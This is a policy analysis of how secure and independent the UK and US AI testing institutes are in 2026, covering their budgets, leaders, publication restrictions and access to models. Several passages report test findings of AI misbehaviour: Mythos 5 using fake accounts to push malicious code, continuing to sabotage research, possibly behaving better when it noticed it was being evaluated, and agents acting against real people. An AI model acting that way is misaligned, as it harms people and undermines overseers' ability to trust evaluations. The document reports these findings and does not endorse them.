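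Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created ARIA and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A similar clause would prevent a minister from closing AISI abruptly, although the Treasury could still cut its budget.

Narayan argued in an October speech that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, because Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until the state appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. The example is also a good argument for a statute, though Narayan didn't intend it as one. The Factory Act 1833 created the inspectors' posts and let them enter a mill without the owner's permission, whereas AISI has to ask for access. The inspectorate lasted until 1975, when it became part of the new Health and Safety Executive.

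### AISI's leaders

Ian Hogarth has chaired AISI and its predecessor since June 2023, but the directors have changed. Oliver Ilott ran the taskforce and then AISI in its first year, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were AISI's directors.

Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI, was the most important recent departure. She stepped back from her full-time roles there and as the prime minister's adviser at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

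The change was orderly, since the government announced it in advance and kept Leung as an adviser. But it shows how much AISI had relied on one person, who led its technical work and advised the prime minister. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course", and that person may have no particular attachment to AISI.

### The American centre's $10 million

ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. That ratio implies about $80 million for AISI, close to £60 million, so the comparison probably leaves out the extra £120 million. Including it would widen the gap.

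Larger figures for AI spending at NIST also cover other teams. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) divided its AI work into three parts: the centre, then called CAISI, the Information Technology Laboratory, and NIST's own use of AI. The laboratory evaluates AI-generated text, images and deepfakes, helps to develop technical standards, and runs the face recognition tests and the new AITE platform. If Congress gives NIST more money for AI, all of it could go to the laboratory rather than to the centre's tests of frontier models.

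The centre's $10 million has to cover many tasks. According to NIST's presentation, CAISI tested models for dangerous abilities, assessed Chinese models, measured models' general abilities, studied how easily outsiders could hijack AI agents and wrote guidelines for other testers. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan added to NIST's workload by naming it in more than 25 recommended actions.

Help from other agencies lets a testing unit do more with its budget. CAISI chaired a taskforce on national-security risks that brought together experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies use the results, so they have a reason to want the testing to continue. However, they might be just as happy to do it themselves, and some have far larger budgets.

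### The American centre's directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but dropped Burns within days. At the time, the administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Accounts differ on how Burns lost the director's post. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still completing the paperwork to join when the department picked someone else. In both accounts, the appointment ended amid a dispute between the White House and Anthropic,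 whose models the centre tests.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July after three months. An official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

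Arvind Raman then became acting head while also serving as director of NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November. By then, staff were also reporting informally to the White House. An acting head can keep tests going, but is in a weak position to ask Congress for more money or to assure recruits of what the centre will be doing in two years.

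AISI has also changed leaders, but its chair stayed throughout and its former technology chief took another role there. The American centre had no comparable continuity at the top in 2026, which left it more dependent on the changing priorities of the Commerce Department and the White House.

### The bill in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, has called for Congress to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. The bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would put the centre into law. The full House and the Senate must still pass the bill before the president can sign it, and it will expire if they have not done so when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

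A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but Congress could still stop funding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, which was also established by statute. CAISI would be safer if Congress also set aside money for it each year that NIST and the Commerce Department couldn't easily spend on something else.

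### Testing units in other countries

Most other governments put their testing units inside an existing ministry, agency or university. The table shows their original arrangements, except for South Korea's law, which came into force later.

| Country | Host | Money | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Government decision |
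| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Within the host's budget | Government decision |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Within the host's budget | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre | Government decision |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Within the mission's budget | Government decision |
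| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | Government decision |

A small unit inside a host organisation doesn't have to pay for its own offices and administration. But its money is harder to trace, so the host could cut testing without anyone outside noticing. Canada's C$10 million a year is less than the American centre receives, even though testing frontier models costs the same in both countries.

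South Korea has gone furthest in giving its AI testing unit a clear legal basis. Its AI Basic Act allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not require the minister to do so, so a later minister could let the institute shrink without breaking the law.

### Why testing costs keep rising

A testing unit with a flat budget can gradually lose the ability to do its job, because each generation of models costs more to test. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In its research briefing, AISI argued that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that nobody should interpret a result about a model's hacking ability without knowing how much computing power the testers used, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

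Part of the reason is that an agent uses computing power at every step. If the testers' budget runs out at step 20 of a 32-step attack, they don't learn whether the model could have finished, and a criminal with more money could let it continue.

Testers also need to make repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. Testers who can afford ten attempts have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, so they would probably conclude that it can't do the attack. A gang that pays for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. To reach a 95% chance, the testers would need about 150 attempts, or 15 times their original budget.

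NIST warned in its presentation that standard security tests often overstate how well a model's safeguards resist attackers who adapt. CAISI therefore built an automated system that tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The system uses more computing than a fixed list of attacks, but it measures how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, which is more useful than knowing that every attack on a list failed.

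Test tasks also have to get longer as models improve. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, if the longest task a model can reliably complete in January takes a skilled person one hour, an equally demanding task the following January would take that person about five hours. Someone has to design the longer task, build a realistic network for it and check that it works. At AISI, staff now also have to monitor runs as they happen.

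Costs need not rise as fast as task length, because computing is getting cheaper and AI can help write the tests. A unit can also run a cheap test on every model first, then run expensive tests only on those that look dangerous. But AISI's warning applies to this shortcut too, because a model that needs a large budget to succeed may look harmless in the cheap test.

AISI can use public supercomputers to test open-weight models, but to test closed ones it has to buy computing from the developers or accept it as a gift. According to HM Treasury, the new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Similar gifts would help a testing unit's budget but make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

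The £60 million a year that AISI originally planned for "current operations" was therefore likely to buy less testing each year, even without inflation. The extra £120 million could offset this for a while. CAISSI's $10 million leaves much less room for expensive tests.

### How exposed are the two units?

The causes that closed innovation labs apply unevenly to AISI and CAISSI.

| What closed the labs | AISI | CAISSI |
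|---|---|---|
| A new leader | Has outlasted two prime ministers, but a minister could close it without a new law | Outlasted the president who created it, with a new name and mandate |
| A change of priority | Ministers are spending more on AI security, but partly on newer units | The administration already gives it trade and industry tasks alongside testing |
| Loss of funding | Has a core budget to March 2030; the period of the extra money is unclear | Depends on what Congress provides each year |
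| Loss of its host | Has already lost DSIT and kept its task | Unlikely, because Congress created NIST in 1901 |
| Hostility from the top | Little sign of it | The administration dropped one director within days |

AISI's greatest weakness is that no law would slow down a minister who prefers one of the newer units or wants to merge them. CAISI is more exposed to neglect. It has a permanent host and a public role, but an administration could leave it underfunded and with no permanent director for years without announcing that it had closed.

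The next British spending review will be an early test. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says that the government will use that review and a 10 Year Plan to set out its longer-term vision. AISI will be more secure if the review raises its yearly budget in line with the cost of testing than if it keeps receiving occasional lump sums. An act of Parliament that created AISI and fixed its duties would be stronger evidence that it will last. The hardest test will come after the next general election, which Britain must hold by August 2029. AISI's current budget runs for several months beyond that date, so a new government that wanted to close it quickly would have to withdraw money rather than wait for a grant to expire, as Colombia's did.

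A permanent director would be a start for CAISSI, but Fall's three months show that filling the post is not enough. Better evidence of lasting capacity would be a director who stayed in office after publishing a finding that the White House disliked, and a budget that grew as testing became more expensive. If Congress passes a law for the centre, the funding it provides the following year will show whether legislators want the testing done or only want the centre to exist.

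## Independence from ministers

A minister who dislikes a testing unit's findings can make it test other models, ask for a softer conclusion, keep the report secret or replace the person in charge, all without closing the unit or cutting its budget. A unit is independent of ministers if it can choose what it tests, reach its own findings, publish them, and keep its people in their posts afterwards. A unit can have some of these freedoms without the others. For example, it might be free to conclude that a chatbot helps people make nerve agents but still need permission to tell anyone.

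| Freedom | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Staff choose within a remit that ministers set | Staff choose within priorities set by the commerce secretary and the White House |
| Reaching a finding | Staff, under a code that requires objectivity | Staff, as far as is known |
| Publishing it | Staff prepare reports, but ministers could block them | White House officials, according to press reports |
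| Keeping one's post | Civil service rules protect most staff; ministers choose the chair | Civil service rules protect career staff; the Commerce Department can replace the director |

No statute guarantees any of these freedoms to either unit as an institution. The difference between them in 2026 was mostly over publication.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the Commerce Department was still expanding CAISI's work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described CAISI's new agreements with three developers as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the lead on testing how well AI models can hack.

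The order's full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The process has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests and a threshold.
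2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

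The agencies only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent. But the order covers hacking, not biological or chemical weapons, so on paper CAISI kept its work on those. The order also does not require CAISI to stop publishing.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which attacks American agencies worry about. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that a classified threshold also lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the NSA has treated two companies' models alike.

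Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews because it had so much of the government's expertise. Within days, though, there was news of a restriction on CAISI.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal did not name its sources, so the exact wording of the instruction is unclear. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the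 president's AI agenda.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's involvement and did not object to secrecy as such. He argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's published work, and that its reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Budd, a member of the president's own party, objected more than a month before August, when ABC News said the first questions from Congress came.

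Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order is ambiguous on this point. It says that agencies should share assessments "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives the NSA director "such a determination", a phrase that more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. If Budd's reading is right, one intelligence official controls both the test and who sees the results.

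### What NIST has published since June

NIST's list of the centre's news and publications includes at least five items from after the reported instruction, so the ABC News report in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

Three are assessments of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) released its findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, though there is no evidence that the two were connected. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

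The other two are guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives companies ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent does something its operators did not intend, from monitoring the agent to shutting it down. One is to share information about incidents publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives draft advice on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do harmful or useful tasks, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

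A full assessment of a leading American model is missing, but such reports had already become rare. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart carried out the most recent pre-deployment assessment of an American model on NIST's list before Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI in June 2025. After that, the centre's reports on particular models mainly covered Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The instruction of June 2026 therefore seems to have closed off a kind of report that the centre was already hardly publishing.

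American models still appear in the assessments of Chinese models as points of comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could hack about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The Kimi K3 study gives less detail about the American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the written results do not name, reached step 28.5. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so the results do not show how well the safeguards work.

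This pattern has several possible explanations. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or may approve reports one at a time. The pause may also have been short, although the GLM-5.2 report appeared before 1 August, the deadline for setting up the classified tests. A more innocent explanation is that the centre never had much freedom to publish what it learned about American models, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what they find. The Congressional Research Service noted that the centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

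### Security, coordination and the move to the White House

The administration reportedly ordered the halt for security reasons. According to Gizmodo, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that criminals could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could show attackers what to try before anyone has fixed the weaknesses.

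This is a good reason to remove details, but a weaker reason to publish nothing about a model. The centre told the public that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and a criminal could download that model the same day. If that finding was safe to publish, a plain statement of how often an American model's safeguards failed probably would be too, at least once the developer had had time to fix them.

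The second reason was coordination, which a White House official cited in October to explain the plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross. According to a report by the technology news site The Information, relayed by Reuters, the official said that there were coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. By November, the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former government officials cited anonymously by ABC News.

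There was probably a coordination problem. The executive order spread responsibility for testing across several agencies, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. But coordination requires the centre's leaders to attend the right meetings and share their results, which they can do without the White House deciding what they publish.

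Cairncross had reportedly helped give the order to stop publishing, so under the October plan the three officials would answer to someone who had already restricted their reports. The Information reported that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios in April to help manage the centre. If so, their influence over it began before the executive order.

ABC News reported the view that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, because it would work closer to the president. AISI's experience gives this some support, since it began with a prime minister's backing, now sits in the Cabinet Office and has several times the American centre's budget. But by November the move had not brought the centre a bigger budget. AISI has also continued to publish results about named American models while being close to the prime minister, so a government can keep its evaluators close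 to its leader and still publish such results.

### Has anyone altered a finding?

Critics of the new arrangement told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The evidence is stronger for one of these accusations than for the other.

There is no public evidence that a minister or White House official has changed a finding at either unit. The American centre has published some findings that would have been unwelcome to an administration that wants a clear lead over China. It said that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and that the model resisted some attacks better than other Chinese models. A White House that was rewriting reports might have changed those findings. The Kimi K3 results would have been harder to change because British staff had also worked on them.

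The evidence for muting is better. If the Journal's account is right, officials muted the centre by telling it not to share its model reviews.

Selective publication can mislead readers even when every report is accurate. Suppose the centre tests five Chinese and five American models and finds that all ten have weak safeguards. If it publishes only the five Chinese reports, readers will reasonably conclude that American models are safer.

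Staff may also censor themselves. A scientist who remembers that Collin Burns lost the director's post within days may word a finding more cautiously or suggest testing something else. Such self-censorship would leave no instruction for a journalist to discover, and it is nearly impossible to distinguish from ordinary scientific caution.

### What AISI withholds and who decides

AISI publishes more about American models than the American centre does. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's published results for the OpenAI model, which AISI tested on 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models had the hacking skills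 of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This short gap is a problem for any government that relies on developers to keep dangerous models under control.

But AISI said in a February 2024 policy paper that it would publish only some of its results and would withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It also keeps details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare their models for the tests. These categories are reasonable, but "sensitive" is broad enough to cover a result that would embarrass a minister during a trade negotiation.

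It is not publicly clear who gives final approval for AISI to publish a report. AISI's staff are civil servants, who work under ministers' direction, so a minister could in principle block publication. Anyone can request an unpublished report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act's exemptions for national security and commercial interests would cover many of the most important ones.

AISI's staff are somewhat better protected in reaching a finding than in publishing it. The Civil Service Code, which has a basis in law, bars officials from ignoring inconvenient facts when they give advice. An official whose manager asks them to do so can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Code protects honest advice given in private but gives officials no right to publish it.

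Civil servants' jobs are fairly secure, at least below the top. Ministers don't normally hire or dismiss them, but they can force out a senior official. In September 2022, Liz Truss's new government removed Tom Scholar, the most senior official at the Treasury, within days of taking office.

The best sign that AISI is free to publish is that it disclosed its own failure in August 2026, when agents in one of its tests took action against real people. Publishing a finding that damaged a policy its ministers cared about would be a harder test. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, so a report that one of those models was unsafe for such work would embarrass the government as well as the company.

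### How a statistics agency publishes bad news

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics is part of the Labor Department, much as CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Every month the bureau publishes employment figures that may embarrass the president.

The bureau's main protection is that it announces the dates of its reports well in advance. Everyone knows when a report is due, so a White House that suppressed one would have to explain its absence the same morning. Under a 1985 directive from the White House budget office, the president and senior advisers can see the figures shortly before the public does, but officials may not comment on them until after the release.

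The rules on dismissal are much weaker. The commissioner who runs the bureau has a four-year term, but the president can end it early. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Five weeks later the bureau published its next report on schedule, showing that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August and that employment had fallen in June.

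Because of its publication calendar, the bureau kept releasing bad news even after the president had dismissed its head for doing so. This is only one episode, and a more compliant commissioner could do damage more slowly, for example by changing the methods. But the episode suggests that a testing unit would benefit greatly from a publication rule even if its director had no job security.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs Britain's National Audit Office and reports to Parliament on government spending, has stronger protection against dismissal. The holder serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. The holder also decides which programmes to examine, whereas AISI's directors can do so only within limits that ministers set.

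Neither arrangement would fit AI testing without changes. AI test results, unlike employment figures, could help someone attack a hospital, and a testing unit can't set publication dates a year ahead because developers decide when to release their models. A workable rule might require the unit to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's release. A named security official could remove dangerous details, but the summary would have to include a note that something had been removed and the general reason. Ministers could still interfere, but they would find it harder to do so unnoticed.

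### What would settle the matter

In the American case, the most useful document would be the June instruction. It would show whether officials stopped all model reports or only those on American models, whether the pause had an end date, and who could grant exceptions. Congress could ask for it, and the commerce secretary could release it without revealing anything about a model.

Congress could also ask for a list of every evaluation the centre has completed since June 2026, giving the model's name, the date and whether the results were published. If the centre had completed ten evaluations of American models and published none, but had published every evaluation of a Chinese model, that would be strong evidence of a political filter. If it had tested hardly any American models, the problem would be access or staffing, and a publication rule wouldn't help much.

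A list wouldn't show whether anyone had altered a result, but the Commerce Department's inspector general could check by comparing the staff's drafts with the final reports and asking who requested each change. Many changes would be innocent, because a good editor also removes claims that the evidence doesn't support. Changes that altered a conclusion without new data or scientific argument would be suspicious, especially if they came from outside the centre.

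AISI could answer most questions about its independence by publishing its approval rule and a yearly count of the reports it has withheld, by reason. Someone outside government would still have to check that the reasons were honest. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret papers, could do that if the prime minister agreed to add AISI to its remit. The committee could then look for reports that AISI had withheld as a security risk even though they contained nothing an attacker could use.

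## Independence from AI companies

A developer that dislikes a testing unit's findings can decline to supply its next model, supply it late, or withhold the version that would reveal the most. Testers know this, so they may soften a finding without anyone asking them to.

### What the access agreements cover

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and to do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, and a spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that they were "ongoing".

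Britain's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover the use of their models in public services and cooperation with AISI. The agreements are not legally binding and don't specify how many days before a release AISI gets a model or which versions it gets.

Testers' findings depend on which version of a model they can use. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers learn that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could explain it without the safeguard. To find out, they need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. They also need to know how the safeguards work in order to attack them efficiently.

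In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal rules on what to block. Anthropic said it had supplied several versions of the filters that screen for weapons requests, along with documents on their design. The companies had shared access to their safeguards but not their training methods, which may explain the conflicting accounts of AISI's access.

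Developers also decide when AISI gets access to their models. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it to the public. Sixty British parliamentarians protested in an open letter, but AISI had no right to earlier access.

### Who sees the results first

Developers see AISI's findings before the public does so that they have time to fix any problems. Sometimes they also publish the findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, has four sections on AISI's tests, covering hacking ability, the strength of safeguards, the model's conduct, and how well a monitor can follow the model's written reasoning.

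AISI gave Mythos 5 tasks in which the first steps, already written for it, undermined a piece of research. Mythos 5 continued undermining the research more often than earlier models had. Anthropic reported this unflattering finding, which it could have left out, but added that it did not consider the result "actively dangerous" because the model had not chosen the first steps itself. That argument is fair, but readers of the report get AISI's result in Anthropic's words, together with its response.

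AISI has disagreed with developers in public. In one of its tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had noticed they were being evaluated. The second explanation would make the better results much less reassuring, so a tester that accepted the developer's account without question could mislead the public.

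Private evaluators can have less freedom. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. It is not public whether AISI's confidentiality agreements contain a similar clause.

### The American request of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general release with strict safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. It offered Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute (AISI) before a release. The Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

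AISI lost early access to the model and access to the version that shows what the model can do. It could still test Fable 5.1 once that was on sale, and the two versions have the same weights. But Fable's safeguards are meant to block the kind of request used in AISI's hacking and biology tests.

Other testers filled part of the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models has no section on AISI. METR tested whether the model could speed up AI research, and firms under contract to Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying and found no universal way past them. These testers were from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic chose them. AISI had contributed a section on hacking ability in June, but the September report lists four benchmarks for that ability and no outside evaluator.

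Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, which helped explain AISI's exclusion. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly also been among those who told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews.

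The official described the request as "our policy with every new frontier model", but this is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release in early September. Either American agencies had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested; Anthropic published results on release |
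| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld; not confirmed by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld; not confirmed by OpenAI |

The last two rows are based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which connected Politico's report to the models the two companies had launched two days before it. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is firmly known to have missed.

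On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and says it covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. A Reuters version in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), says neither company had yet commented. Both accounts describe permission to share models, but neither says when AISI received Mythos 5.1 or what it found.

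The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Measured from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. Anthropic released at least two models in that time, so even a short interruption can make a testing unit miss a whole generation of models.

### Why the companies complied

Politico and Reuters reported that the White House asked the companies to stop, while Butcher says it "ordered" them to. None of these reports mentions a legal order, but the companies had good reason to take a request seriously.

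In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts. Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). President Trump's June order had promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet.

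AISI therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers. A British law would only partly fix this. A power to inspect models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. And a company facing both a British demand and an American export ban would almost certainly obey the US government, which can shut down its main business.

How AISI regained its access creates another difficulty. If a minister has to lobby for access to models, an embarrassing report on an American company can weaken the minister's position in the next negotiation. There is no evidence that Narayan promised anything in return, but AISI's staff know that Narayan secured their access.

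### Testers who come from developers and go back

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for a company that builds them. AISI's senior scientists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year and said he would give the money to charity.

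American conflict-of-interest rules are stricter for federal employees in office than for those who have left. It is a crime for a federal employee to work on a matter that affects a company in which they own shares, with some small exemptions, or with which they are negotiating a job. New employees must normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. After leaving government, employees may never represent a company before it on a specific matter they handled in office, but they can advise the company behind the scenes.

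The one-year rule is a burden for a small testing unit. If the American centre hired someone from OpenAI for two years, that person might spend half the appointment unable to test OpenAI's models, which they probably understand better than anyone else at the centre.

British civil servants must declare shares that their official work could make more valuable, but they do not have to avoid work involving a former employer for any fixed period. Under the Business Appointment Rules, senior officials need approval for outside work for two years after they leave, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. For example, the committee that vetted Sunak's jobs barred him from lobbying ministers for two years after he left office. Junior staff need approval only in some circumstances, such as when they have dealt with the new employer, which would apply to many AISI testers.

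The British rules are partly meant to stop a company from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who knows its competitors' secrets. An AISI researcher who has attacked three companies' unreleased safeguards clearly knows such secrets. But breaking the rules is not a crime, and nobody can easily check what a former tester tells new colleagues.

Research on other professions gives conflicting evidence about whether the hope of a private-sector job makes officials lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had, on average, brought tougher cases, perhaps to show their skill.

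AI testers resemble the lawyers when they attack a model, because breaking a famous safeguard impresses future employers. They may be more like the patent examiners when they decide how alarming to make a result sound or whether to publish it, because a cautious choice is easy to defend and a company would welcome it. The greater risk is therefore in the wording and release of reports. AISI could reduce that risk by having someone with no ties to the developer review them.

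Former AISI staff sometimes criticize the AI industry. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

### Research money and shared tools

AISI also works with the companies as a research partner. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The fund does not pay AISI's testers, so a harsh report would not threaten their salaries, but it could put at risk a programme that AISI's leaders care about.

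AISI and Anthropic also share tools. Anthropic built Petri, free software that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour, on AISI's Inspect platform. AISI used an early version of Petri when it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A developer and a tester that use the same method may miss the same things. This is a more likely problem than a trick hidden in the code, which anyone can examine.

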